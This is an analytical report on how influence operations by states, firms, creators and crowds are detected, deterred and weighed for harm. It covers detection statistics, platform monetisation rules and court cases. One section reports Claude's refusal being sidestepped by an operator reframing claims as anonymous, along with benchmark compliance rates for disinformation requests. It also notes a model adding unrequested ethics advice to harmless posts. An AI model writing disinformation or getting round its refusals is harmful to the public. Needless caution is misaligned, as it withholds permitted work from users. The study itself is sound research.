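The items can also be times. To find cryptocurrency scams, Pacheco and colleagues divided the calendar into half-hour blocks and compared when accounts posted.

Researchers use very different thresholds for deciding which links to keep. Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 1% of links when comparing images and the strongest 0.5% when comparing retweets. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) merged five networks, based on features such as hashtags, wording and images, and kept one link in 100,000. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes such thresholds as arbitrary and warns that they reduce a complex matter to a yes-or-no label.

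### Who looks coordinated and who doesn't

The example doesn't show who controls A, B and C. They could be one person's personas, three party members who read the same newsletter, or creators who took the same course. D, E and F could all be spreading the same false story for the same reason, each linking to their own website. The network would pick out A, B and C, even if they were the party members, and miss D, E and F despite their common aim.

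The same ambiguity appears in real data. Pacheco and colleagues found three clusters, totaling 315 accounts, that kept posting the same images about the 2019 Hong Kong protests. One supported the protests and two opposed them. Their largest hashtag cluster on a single day had 404 accounts, which had posted through an app called "Backfire Trump". The app tweeted at the president about gun deaths on its users' behalf, much as cyborg propaganda does. Pacheco and colleagues say that their method doesn't show whether coordination is authentic or what its purpose is.

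Creators who copy a trend cause the same difficulty. For example, the owners of the TikTok accounts that announced a nonexistent curfew may only have noticed that curfew videos did well.

AI agents can also coordinate without anyone giving orders. In the simulations in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), agents that merely knew which others shared their goal coordinated almost as much as agents that deliberated and voted. An investigator who found a group of agents like this could spend a long time looking for a central operator when there is none.

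### Separating coordination from coincidence

A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If only one innocent pair in 100,000 looked suspicious, there would be about five million false links.

Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, therefore compare each pair with what chance would produce. They randomly reassign hashtags, links and retweets to accounts, while keeping accounts about as active and items about as popular as they really were. They do this 100,000 times for each combination of activity levels and calculate:

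p-value = (1 + number of random similarities at least as high as the real one) ÷ (1 + number of random draws)

In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74, so a fixed threshold would treat them the same way. But a score at least that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, and more than 90% of the time for the other pair because it was so active.

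Silva and colleagues tested the method on nine known operations, all by state actors. On average, the best version ranked an operation's account above an ordinary one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was almost perfect on a Venezuelan operation but scored only 34% on one of the Iranian ones.

About half of the operations' 9,822 accounts were not ranked because they had shared too few items that at least ten accounts had used. A creator who posts only original videos would be left out for the same reason.

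Group size also limits detection. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, work out how strong a signal a group must give before a practical test can notice it. For small groups in a large population:

signal needed ≈ √(number of accounts in the population) ÷ (number of accounts in the group − 1)

The signal measures how unusually close together the group's members act, and is zero if their timing looks like chance. In a population of 10,000 accounts, a group of 100 needs a signal of about 1 to be detected, or a typical p-value of 0.13 for its pairs. A group of ten needs a signal of about 11, or a typical p-value of roughly six in a million. The formula is undefined for a lone operator with one account because it would require dividing by zero.

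In theory, combining evidence from four independent behaviors, such as hashtags and replies, would halve the signal needed to detect a campaign. The gain was smaller in the 26 operations that Iannucci and colleagues examined, partly because most pairs of accounts overlapped in only one or two behaviors.

They also found that a search for tightly connected clusters nearly always finds one, whether or not it matches the operation. Under one of their four models of chance, they identified 51 combinations of operation and behavior where the signal appeared too weak to detect. One search method still returned a significantly dense cluster in 47 of them, but its cluster matched the operation better than a random selection in only 15. A dense cluster by itself is therefore weak evidence of coordination.

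Even these results may be too favorable, because the data include only operations that platforms caught and leave out accounts that hid better.

### When AI rewords the messages

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested detectors on campaigns in which AI had reworded or translated each message. The study added channels spreading fictional stories to a copy of real data from 195 Telegram channels about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting worked only on campaigns that showed those signs.

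A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better. It found every campaign that pushed its story four times a day on each channel, even when half the channels posted in Russian and half in English. But when ten channels each pushed a vaguer story once a day, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found, on average, at most one member of the campaign.

When the threshold was low enough to find 80% of the members in the hardest case, the detector also flagged about 17% of the ordinary channels. It flagged 30% of those devoted to "alternative geopolitics" and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some groups were tiny, with only eight Israeli channels, so the exact rates are unreliable. The rates probably differ because channels that relay the same sources resemble one another, and some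 political communities have more such channels.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis then replaced the ordinary channels with AI agents, and every detector failed. The agents' posts were about 40 times as similar to one another as real channels' posts were. This is mainly a flaw in the simulation, although posts on real platforms may also become more alike as more people write with AI. Some of the simulated ordinary channels also repeated a campaign's story, and the detector then flagged them as members. When a campaign has no central operator, it may be impossible to distinguish its members from the people it has persuaded.

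### X's location display

In 2025, X began showing where each account is based. Isaacson (2025), in *X Feature Exposes Foreign MAGA Accounts Posing as Americans*, reported that dozens of accounts supporting Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement originated abroad. Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026), in *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, mention popular accounts with names such as "TRUMP_ARMY_" and "IvankaNews_" that turned out to be based outside the United States. According to TechyGeeksHome's *How to Block or Hide X (Twitter) Accounts by Country* (2026), X still displayed locations in October 2026 but offered no way to filter out all accounts from a country.

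Showing where an account is based works well against independent creators who live abroad and pose as locals. Readers can see that a self-described "American patriot" is posting from another country, even if they don't know the creator's motive.

But location labels can mislead. An American who lives or travels abroad could look like an impostor, and an operator who uses a VPN or a foreign phone number, as the Iranians banned by Anthropic did, might look like a local. Even a correct label doesn't distinguish a government employee from someone in the same country who wants advertising money, and it can't expose people who deceive their own compatriots.

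### Tips and access to data

Tips can provide names and motives, which the automated methods rarely do. All Eyes on Wagner, whose tip led Anthropic to the operation in Bangui, also independently confirmed who was involved. Reporters asked the creator of Britain Today about his motive and learned that he wanted money. Companies also pass on technical clues. Anthropic published the identifier of LKM's deployment and a sample of its sites so that others could look for the rest. But few people will investigate a page with only 5,000 followers.

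Platforms have the best data and decide how much of it to reveal. In August 2026, X announced that it had found a farm of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). Only 200 of them (0.1%) had posted in ways that could manipulate the American debate about AI and energy. In October, X suspended 13,000 accounts with alleged links to Iran, China and Russia (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*). Both announcements were about states that investigators already watch.

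Outsiders who might check such claims have lost organizations as well as access to data. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) connects X's August announcement with the dismantling of American efforts to counter disinformation, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center. DiResta has a personal stake in the argument, having helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project that has been accused of censorship.

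Yang and Menczer found fox8 by searching months of old tweets, and warned that such work might be impossible to repeat without free access. Research on X has continued, but much of it now relies on old material. Silva et al. and Iannucci et al. both used collections of operations that platforms had already identified. Telegram is more open. Antonakaki and Ioannidis downloaded more than a million messages from its public channels through the official interface.

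Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right they lack in most of the world. Very large platforms must let qualifying researchers study data that is already public, and vetted researchers can also request non-public data through a national regulator. In both cases the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which could include a network of pages aimed at German voters. A study of invented news aimed at villagers in Bangladesh would be much harder to justify, even if the news appeared on the same platform.

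## Deterring and disrupting many small actors

Finding an influence operation doesn't stop it. The political scientist Glenn Snyder, writing about nuclear-armed states around 1960, distinguished two ways to discourage an opponent. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to penalize the opponent after the act. Deterrence by denial means making the act unlikely to succeed or be worthwhile.

Punishment requires an identifiable actor, something that actor would hate to lose, and a threat the actor believes. As a rough rule, it works if:

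chance of punishment × cost of punishment > expected gain

Suppose a British court could fine a foreign creator $100,000 for a month of posts that earned $1,500. The fine would deter him only if he thought the chance of having to pay it was above 1.5%. For someone running an anonymous page from Pakistan, the real chance is probably far lower.

Denial doesn't require identifying the actor, because a platform can remove a page without knowing who owns it. But the owner can create another, so the platform has to remove pages quickly and repeatedly.

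| Actor | Identifiable? | Something to lose? | Credible threat? | What denial would have to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | The country often, the office rarely | Trade, diplomatic standing, officials' freedom to travel | Sometimes, but leaders may accept the cost | So little effect that the work isn't worth its budget |
| Firms | Often | Contracts, bank accounts, other clients | Yes, where courts work and the firm has assets | Results so poor that clients stop paying |
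| Creators | By the platform that pays them, seldom by anyone else | An account and its income | Rarely, if they live abroad | Income below the cost of starting again |
| Believers | Often, since many use their own names | Jobs, reputation, liberty | Rarely, since most of their posts are legal | A smaller audience, which may not discourage them |

Denial is best suited to creators, because platforms control what they want, and least suited to believers. For example, after Discord closed Reconquista Germanica's server, the replacement grew larger than the original within three months.

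### The creator's calculation

A creator whose account earns R a month, and costs K to replace, makes a profit if the account lasts longer than:

break-even life in months = K ÷ R

The creator of Britain Today earned about $1,500 a month from one page. Assuming a new page costs $300 to set up, he would break even in about six days. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Monthly income | Replacement costs $100 | $300 | $1,000 |
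|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 2 days | 6 days | 20 days |
| $375 | 8 days | 24 days | 80 days |
| $150 | 20 days | 60 days | 200 days |

A platform can make influence accounts unprofitable by removing them sooner, making them harder to replace or paying their operators less. Cutting income by 90% raises the break-even point as much as making replacement ten times as expensive.

The $300 does not include the time it takes to rebuild an audience. If the creator needs three months to qualify for payments again, and could have earned $200 a month doing something else, the total cost is $900 and the break-even point is 18 days.

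Many accounts last much longer than that. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) tracked YouTube channels listed for sale on the marketplace Fameswap and found that about 85% survived for 200 days. The researchers had expected more suspensions, because selling a channel probably breaks YouTube's rules. A channel that earned $1,500 a month for 200 days would bring in about $10,000. Not all of these channels were deceptive, but of those that new owners repurposed, 53% went on to carry content on sensitive subjects.

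Platforms could also change when they pay. If a platform held all earnings for a fixed period, and kept whatever it was still holding when it removed an account, then:

break-even life = K ÷ R + holding period

With a 90-day hold on payments, the creator in the first example would need his page to survive for 96 days instead of six. YouTube can already withhold earnings linked to violations and delay payment for up to 90 days while it investigates. Holding everyone's money would hurt honest creators who need it for rent, so a platform might reasonably limit the hold to new accounts.

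### Account bans and returns

Removals often come too late to affect this calculation. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports that Meta deleted Britain Today's accounts after the Bureau's reporters flagged them, but by then the posts had millions of views. The fake Canadian news channels that DFRLab found also drew millions of views before YouTube removed most of the channels.

YouTube also removed every anti-Labour channel that the Guardian flagged, according to a company statement in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *YouTube channels spreading fake, anti-Labour videos viewed 1.2bn times in 2025* (2025). Channels that no newspaper flags may be less likely to be removed. DFRLab found that 23 of the 26 AI-made war channels in its later study were still active in March 2026. New channels with the same signs of AI production had appeared while others vanished.

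YouTube has acted against some very large channels. Tubefilter's *YouTube has banned some slop channels* (2026) reports that at least 18 AI-slop channels had disappeared or lost their videos by January 2026, including one with over 1.2 billion views. That channel posted Dragon Ball videos, so its removal is weak evidence of how YouTube treats political content.

People who lose an account often come back. Douglass Mackey, an American who posted pro-Trump material as "Ricky Vaughn", used three Twitter accounts in succession in the autumn of 2016, opening the third on about the day Twitter suspended the second. Anthropic expects the operator in Bangladesh to try to return, and has built detection around that operation's habits instead of relying on the ban. The marketer in Kenya, the subject of OpenAI's tip, had returned to OpenAI's service after earlier misuse. A ban by one AI company may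 send the operator to another unless the companies share what they know.

Removing all of a creator's accounts together makes them harder to replace. Outlook Respawn's *Google AI spam system terminated 130K channels in six months* reports that Google researchers have described a system that does this. It removed 130,000 channels in 50,000 clusters from a "major online video platform", which Google has not confirmed to be YouTube. This could hurt someone like Caleb Chan, who protects his business by running many channels. It could also hurt students of the same course, who make similar channels, and legitimate media companies that run several.

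### Loss of advertising payments

In July 2025 YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content". The change was minor, since YouTube had never allowed payments for mass-produced videos. The rule covers videos made from a template with little variation, including AI-generated ones that add no original insight. It also says videos should be made for viewers' enjoyment or education, "rather than for the sole purpose of getting views", which is close to a ban on paying creators who seek revenue.

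A creator who breaks the rule can lose payments for the whole channel, and YouTube forbids owners to open new channels to get around a penalty. But its reviewers can't check every video, and the rule targets repetitive videos more than false ones. A channel that invents a different story each day might pass, and language models make it easy to produce that many stories.

Meta's rules have a similar gap, because they target people who repeatedly reuse others' posts. Penalties include lower reach and loss of payments. By July 2025 Meta had also acted against 500,000 profiles for spam or fake engagement, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta moves to curb AI-driven 'unoriginal' content on Facebook*. The Nation's *Meta tightens Facebook rules to reward original content and curb copycats* reports that reposts with a new border, caption or playback speed now count as unoriginal.

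Meta says it is making progress. It removed more than 20 million accounts that impersonated large creators in 2025, and reports of such impersonation fell by 33%, according to ProPakistani (2026). But these figures measure theft from popular creators, not political deception. The fake Starmer speech was presumably original by Meta's definition, because its creator hadn't copied it. The creator was still earning money in 2026, months after the first of these rules took effect.

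X has a narrower rule. Since March 3, 2026, a creator who posts an AI-generated video of armed conflict without labeling it loses payments for 90 days, and a second violation permanently bars them from the payment program, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators*. The account can still share such videos, as 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI-generated war footage* (2026) points out. The penalty should discourage people who post for money, but it will not deter governments or people who post out of conviction.

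None of the three companies has published figures on how many creators gave up after losing payments. The YouTube host "Felmon" switched to a pro-Trump channel after his anti-Trump videos became less popular, which suggests that creators who lose money on one subject may move to another that could also be harmful.

### Refusals by AI models

AI companies can practice denial by training their models to refuse harmful requests, but users sometimes respond by changing only the form of the request. The Russian operator in Bangui asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. According to Anthropic, Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. The refusal still gave some protection to the people he had wanted to name.

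*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models comply with such requests. Each week, its system collects about a million items from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran, extracts the claims, and selects 50 that would do serious harm if many people believed them. It then prompts 17 models to write social media posts supporting each claim, using four versions of the request that range from a bare instruction to one that gives the model the role of a news influencer or campaigner.

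Another model judges the answers, and it agreed with human judges 92.3% of the time. A model's integrity score is the share of its answers that neither repeat the claim at full strength nor make it worse. The researchers also asked for posts about 50 harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, to see which models avoid politics altogether.

| Model | Integrity score | Compliance with harmless requests |
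|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.8% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 74.7% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 36.2% | 98% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21.7% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B | 9.3% | 96% |

Some of the high scores come from general caution. Haiku added unrequested advice about journalism ethics to harmless posts, which the judge counted as weakening them. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, complied with only 24% of requests about accurate claims critical of China, so censorship may explain part of its score. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time but toned down about a third of the claims.

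Operators can choose their model, so one cautious company can't protect the public alone. Anyone Claude refuses can download Gemma or Ministral and run it privately. Models also complied most often when given a plain instruction, so a beginner who knows no tricks is at no disadvantage. Newer models don't always refuse more often. Claude Opus 5 complied with 13.2% of requests, compared with about 3% for its predecessor.

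Refusals probably hinder a creator less than they hinder a state. A propagandist with orders to spread a particular claim needs a model that will write about it, but a creator who doesn't care which story he tells can try a different story when a model refuses. Even Haiku complied with about one in 11 requests. The benchmark can't confirm this difference, because all of its claims come from state-linked sources. It is also entirely in English and doesn't measure whether the posts would have any effect.

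### Identity checks for AI accounts

AI companies could ask new customers for proof of identity. The Bangladeshi operator used 29 Claude accounts, and the Iranians whom Anthropic banned had registered with foreign phone numbers. If each account had required a different person's passport, both would have had more trouble opening them.

The price of phone verification gives a rough idea of the added cost. At the Cambridge index's average prices, 29 verifications would cost about $143 in Japan, which has photo ID rules, or $3 in the United Kingdom. Even $143 is only a tenth of what Britain Today earned in a month. Buying a way past a passport check would presumably be harder than buying a phone number, but people can rent out their identities, and some operators already reach Claude through third-party services.

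Such checks would also burden people with good reasons to stay anonymous. A dissident in Iran might not want a foreign company to hold a copy of her passport alongside her conversations. People who run models on their own computers would avoid the checks.

### Douglass Mackey and the limits of conspiracy law

By September 2016, Mackey had 51,000 followers. On November 1 and 2, he posted or reposted three images that falsely told Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by text message. More than four years later, prosecutors charged him under Section 241, a federal law against conspiring to injure people in the exercise of their rights. A jury convicted him in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to seven months in prison.

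In *United States v. Mackey* (2025), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the conviction. Section 241 applies only to conspiracies, so prosecutors had to prove that Mackey knowingly joined an agreement. Posting the images alone would not have violated the law, even if he had intended to stop people from voting.

Their main evidence came from a private Twitter group called the War Room, where members had discussed similar images. Mackey belonged to the group but hadn't posted there for two weeks. Only 12 messages concerned the scheme, in a group that received more than 600 a day, and nobody could prove that he had read them. He said he had found the images on the public forum 4chan.

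In a loosely coordinated campaign, a thousand people may post the same false image from a public forum and have the same aim without having agreed to anything. The law has a better chance of reaching the organizers. A War Room member known as "Microchip", who had discussed tactics in writing, pleaded guilty.

The court added that images "precisely similar" to those in the group would have been some evidence of an agreement. AI that rewords each post could remove that evidence, whether or not its users want to hide anything.

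The judges ruled narrowly, without deciding whether the Constitution protects lies about how to vote. *Challenging the Government's Proof of Conspiratorial Intent, Part 2*, a commentary by the law firm Patterson Belknap, says the decision might look like a "purposeful punt" on such questions. A law that covered one person acting alone would raise those questions directly.

Denial worked much faster in this case. Clinton's campaign contacted its text-message supplier on October 29, before Mackey posted anything. By November 2, the company that controlled the number was automatically replying that the advertisements had nothing to do with the campaign. About 98% of the roughly 5,000 people who texted the number got this warning. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Mackey's posts kept anyone from voting.

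### Steve Kramer and the companies that carried his calls

Two days before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, thousands of voters heard a fake Joe Biden tell them by phone to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the calls. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a street magician made the recording with AI for $150, and a calling company placed 9,581 calls.

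The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Kramer $6 million, or about $626 per call. The offense was displaying another person's phone number with intent to cause harm, so the same fine could have applied if a human impressionist had voiced the calls. State prosecutors charged him with 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all 22 (NHPR, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). Kramer admitted making the calls but said he had meant them as a warning about AI.

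Kramer also ignored a civil suit by the League of Women Voters. The judge ruled against him by default and ordered him to pay three voters a total of $22,500. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December that he refused to pay either that sum or the federal fine. His identity was known, but the authorities still have to collect the money.

The companies behaved very differently from Kramer. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. All three corporate defendants in the civil suit settled, according to Free Speech For People, a legal group on the voters' side. A phone company has other customers and needs to stay on good terms with its regulator, while Kramer could stop answering letters. One case can't establish a rule, but it supports suing the businesses that small actors depend on.

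Companies that sell influence should be vulnerable in the same way. Governments can also impose sanctions, which freeze a firm's assets and prohibit people from dealing with it. In March 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned two Russian companies, the Social Design Agency and Structura, which it accused of running influence campaigns for the Kremlin. Sanctions may have little effect on a firm paid at home by its own government, but an agency with foreign clients and rented servers would have much more to lose, provided investigators could prove what it had done.

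### The Russian bot farm and the closed offices

The Justice Department (2024) had an easier target in July 2024, when it seized two domain names and searched 968 accounts on X. It said that the Russian state broadcaster RT had developed the bot farm behind the accounts and that Russia's Federal Security Service operated it. X suspended the remaining accounts. American, Canadian and Dutch agencies publicly described the software so that platforms could recognize it.

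The disruption was denial rather than punishment, since the officers responsible were presumably safe in Russia. It worked because a single system ran all 968 accounts. If 968 creators had each opened one account, there would have been no common software to expose, and most of them might not have broken any law. It is unclear how long the disruption lasted, since the Russians could have bought new domains.

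The US government has since closed some of the offices that did such work. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. In April, the State Department closed the successor to its Global Engagement Center. Courts can still authorize seizures and searches, the FCC can fine people who fake a caller's number, and states can enforce their election laws. Platforms and AI companies can act under their own rules.

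These closures probably matter less for countering small actors than for countering states, because the offices dealt with foreign influence and had little to do with domestic campaigns or commercial clickbait. But they may make it harder to tell small actors from states. A platform that finds an ambiguous network now has fewer officials to ask whether a foreign government is behind it.

### The free-speech objection

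Most of what these actors post is legal in the United States. Mackey's prosecutors accepted that almost all of his posts were lawful, although some were false and others were derogatory toward women and minorities. A government that could punish false political speech would have to decide what was false, and it would be tempted to start with its opponents' claims. Detectors' false alarms strengthen the case against giving a government this power, because the accounts they wrongly flag belong to real people.

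One reply is to limit the law to lies about voting facts, such as the date of an election or whether people can vote by text. Officials know the right answers, and a voter who believes the lie may lose their vote. Such a law could cover Mackey's images without restricting his opinions about Clinton. It wouldn't cover most election-fraud rumors, including SharpieGate, whose best-known spreader believed what she wrote.

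Another response is to punish deceptive conduct regardless of the message. Kramer's federal fine, for example, concerned the phone number he displayed. The same reasoning would allow rules against impersonating real people or hiding who paid for a campaign. Anonymous speech is harder to regulate, because a persona can protect a whistleblower as well as hide a paid operator.

Platforms can also stop paying for a post without removing it. This is the best response to creators, because freedom of speech doesn't include a right to advertising revenue, but it wouldn't restrain believers, who post for free. Losing an income is still a real penalty, and a vague word like "inauthentic" lets a company punish views it dislikes. YouTube says it enforces its rules regardless of political viewpoint. Outsiders could check that more easily if it published its reasons for each decision.

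### Duties under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act places duties on platforms rather than speakers. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to civic discourse. DFRLab argues that AI-made political videos that aren't disclosed as such could fall under these articles if they spread widely. It adds that the rules on recommendation systems in Articles 27 and 38 may also apply.

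This approach suits small actors because a regulator doesn't have to identify any of them. It can instead ask why a platform recommended their videos and placed advertisements on them. Unlike anonymous creators, the platform can be punished, because its identity is known, it has a great deal to lose, and the European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

There is little evidence yet that the duties have reduced this kind of content. They had applied to YouTube for almost two years when the war channels became active in the summer of 2025, and most of those channels were still online the following March. Stricter enforcement might change that, but it would also give platforms a reason to remove legal speech, because they would face a large fine for leaving a video up and none for taking it down.

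## Estimating the risk from many small actors

Regulators and platforms cannot pursue everyone, so they have to decide which actors to prioritize. One state campaign usually looks more dangerous than one creator, but there may be thousands of creators. To compare them, an analyst has to estimate the total harm each kind of actor does.

### The expected-harm formula

For each kind of actor, over a year:

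expected harm = number of attempts × chance of reaching an audience × size of that audience × harm per person exposed

The total risk is the sum of the risks from states, firms, creators, lone operators, movements and crowds. An attempt can be defined as a single video or a whole campaign, as long as the other numbers use the same unit.

Suppose states run 20 campaigns, half of which reach an average of 400,000 people. Creators post 50,000 videos, of which 2% reach 20,000 people each. The states reach 4 million people and the creators reach 20 million. The creators therefore do more harm, unless a state campaign harms each person it reaches at least five times as much as a creator's video does. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ratio of harm per person.

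Errors also multiply, so if each of the four numbers could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81. Some errors will probably cancel out, but even if they are independent, the result is uncertain by a factor of about nine. The formula is therefore more useful for finding which number matters than for producing a total.

The average effect of influence operations can hide rare successes. Secondary Infektion's forgeries typically drew no response from real users, yet one set of documents reached Jeremy Corbyn. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding like that, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. A large population of small actors can make that many attempts in a day.

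### Effects on opinions, votes and violence

The best-known field evidence is a study, cited by Schroeder and colleagues, of the Internet Research Agency's activity on Twitter in 2016. The study found that 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and it detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

Creators people choose to follow can have more influence. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators from August to December 2024. The most effective encouragement was a series of nine quizzes about the creators, worth $20 each. Participants who took the quizzes watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per creator.

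Their policy views ended up about 0.1 standard deviations to the left of the views of people who had followed non-political creators. A shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 54th. Those who followed mainly political creators were also several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. The researchers found no effect on turnout or protest.

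Part of the gap in policy views arose because the comparison group moved to the right. Chmel and colleagues think this happened because the quizzes led its members to spend more time on social media, where right-wing content was doing well.

In a study by Chmel and colleagues, creators who rarely discussed politics changed policy views about as much as political creators did, with far fewer political videos, and participants trusted them more. This is a reason to doubt that an anonymous page of AI-made outrage has the same effect per view. The researchers suggest that their estimates may be too low, because people who choose a creator themselves probably feel a stronger connection. But those people are also more likely to agree with the creator already, which leaves less room for persuasion.

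Small effects are hard to detect. By a common rule of thumb:

people needed in each group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

An experiment needs about 1,600 people per group to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, but about 160,000 to detect an effect of 0.01. The smaller effect could still matter. If opinion is evenly divided and 10 million people see a campaign, a shift of 0.01 standard deviations would move about 40,000 of them from one side of the issue to the other.

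None of these studies measured violence, which is rare enough that it might not occur in an experiment's sample. If 4,716 people saw a campaign and none became violent, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,600, which would be more than 6,000 people in an audience of 10 million. This is an upper limit, and there is no reason to think the real figure is near it.

Tracing a riot back to a rumor doesn't show that the rumor caused it, because people who are already angry may be more likely both to share a rumor and to join a riot. Comparing similar towns that a rumor reached at different times would give better evidence.

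### Changing the conversation

A campaign can also succeed without persuading anyone. In *State-sponsored agenda setting*, Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) studied Storm-1516, a Russian-aligned campaign that plants invented stories and pays influencers to spread them. They chose 11 stories about luxuries that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife had supposedly bought, including yachts and a Bugatti.

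The researchers could follow each story by its keywords. For example, almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and a Bugatti together before that story appeared. For each story, the researchers compared each week's posts on X with those from the four weeks before its release.

| Share of the total | Before the story | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about Zelenskyy with the story's keywords | Under 0.1% | 7.6% | About 1% |
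| Posts about Zelenskyy that alleged or implied corruption | 10% | 17% | Back to about 10% |
| Google searches about Zelenskyy with the story's keywords | 0.1% | About 5% | About 2.5% |

The same jump followed 11 releases on different dates, which is good evidence that the stories changed what people discussed. The search data also make it less likely that bots produced the whole effect. The corruption figures are less exact because the language model that classified the posts missed about 42% of those that human coders counted as alleging corruption.

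Each effect was brief. Over the 78 weeks, the 11 stories raised the share of posts alleging corruption by about a tenth. Warren and colleagues estimate that Storm-1516 could have influenced 7% to 10% of discussion of its chosen topics throughout the period if its other stories did equally well. That is a big assumption, because a story about a president's Bugatti is unusually catchy.

Darren Linvill, one of the researchers, argues in Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026) that changing the conversation can be as powerful as changing minds, because policymakers may mistake what people discuss for what they believe. Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene, for example, linked to the yacht story while arguing against aid to Ukraine. But she might have opposed the aid anyway, and the study doesn't show that the stories changed any legislator's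 vote.

This complicates the formula, because a story that reaches one legislator could do more harm than one that reaches 100,000 other people. It also complicates the null result from 2016. Warren and colleagues point out that comparing people who saw a campaign's posts with people who didn't will miss some of the campaign's influence if the second group heard the same story from friends.

### What is known about each kind of actor

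The table fills in the formula as far as the evidence allows. "Measured" means someone counted the quantity in at least one case, and "estimated" means the figure depends on a model or a comparison with something similar.

| Actor | Attempts | Chance of reaching an audience | Audience | Effect per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Measured for Storm-1516: about one story a week | Measured for 11 of its stories: all spread | Estimated: 224 million views for Iranian accounts after the 2025 strikes | Measured: no detectable change in opinion in 2016 |
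| Firms | Unknown | Estimated: low for fake comments, higher for articles that editors accept | Unknown | Unknown |
| Creators | Measured for some networks | Unknown | Measured in views, unknown in people | Estimated from trusted human creators: about 0.1 standard deviations over months |
| Lone operators | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown for posts, estimated for conversations |
| Movements | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
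| Crowds | Unknown, since most rumors die unnoticed | Unknown | Measured in posts for a few viral rumors | Unknown |

The Iranian figure comes from CSIS's *Tapping into America’s Distaste for Forever Wars*, which also counted 126,000 engagements, about one for every 1,800 views. The figure is for views rather than people, so two million people who each saw 112 posts would produce the same total.

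The row for states has the most numbers because researchers have studied states the most. An analyst who treats every unknown as zero will conclude that states cause nearly all of the harm, a result that reflects only where researchers looked.

The most useful missing number for estimating the risk from creators is probably the effect of AI-made channels on each viewer. View counts already show that the audience can be large. If the effect per viewer is close to zero, the channels do little harm, apart from any influence on what people talk about.

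### Correlation without coordination

The formula adds up attempts as if each actor chose a subject independently. That assumption is wrong for creators who watch the same trending list, students who take the same course, and people who ask similar chatbots for ideas.

Suppose each of 1,000 creators posts about a particular false claim on 1% of days, for an average of ten videos a day. If they choose independently, there will usually be between four and 16 videos. If they all follow the same trend, there could be none for 99 days and 1,000 on the hundredth. The average is still ten. For cases in between:

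typical daily variation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

Suppose each creator has the same chance of posting about a claim on a given day. If their choices are uncorrelated, the number of videos typically varies by about three from the average. A correlation of only 0.05 between any two creators' choices raises that to 22.

A platform with enough reviewers for 20 videos a day would cope if creators acted independently, but not if many posted at once. A sudden burst of videos may also be more persuasive than the same number spread over months. Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI personas that seem independent could create an illusion of agreement, because people treat other people's opinions as evidence. A thousand creators who copied one another could create the same illusion without intending to.

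Adding up the audiences of many small actors can overstate their total reach, because those audiences may overlap. If 50 channels each reach 100,000 people, together they may reach five million people or the same 100,000 people 50 times. Only the platform hosting the channels can easily measure the overlap.

States can also spread matching messages without agreeing to do so. An analyst told RFE/RL that there was no concrete evidence that Iran, Russia and China directly plan propaganda together, but that they "absolutely use each other's content".

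### When a state hires or imitates small actors

A state can pay creators who already have an audience, as happens in the Storm-1516 campaign. Warren and colleagues cite a CNN report in which a pro-Trump influencer said that a Russian agent had paid him $100 to post a fake video about voter fraud. The French agency Viginum examined 77 of the campaign's stories and found no widespread use of bots or coordinated fake accounts to promote them. A detector that looks for fake accounts would therefore miss most of the people who spread the stories.

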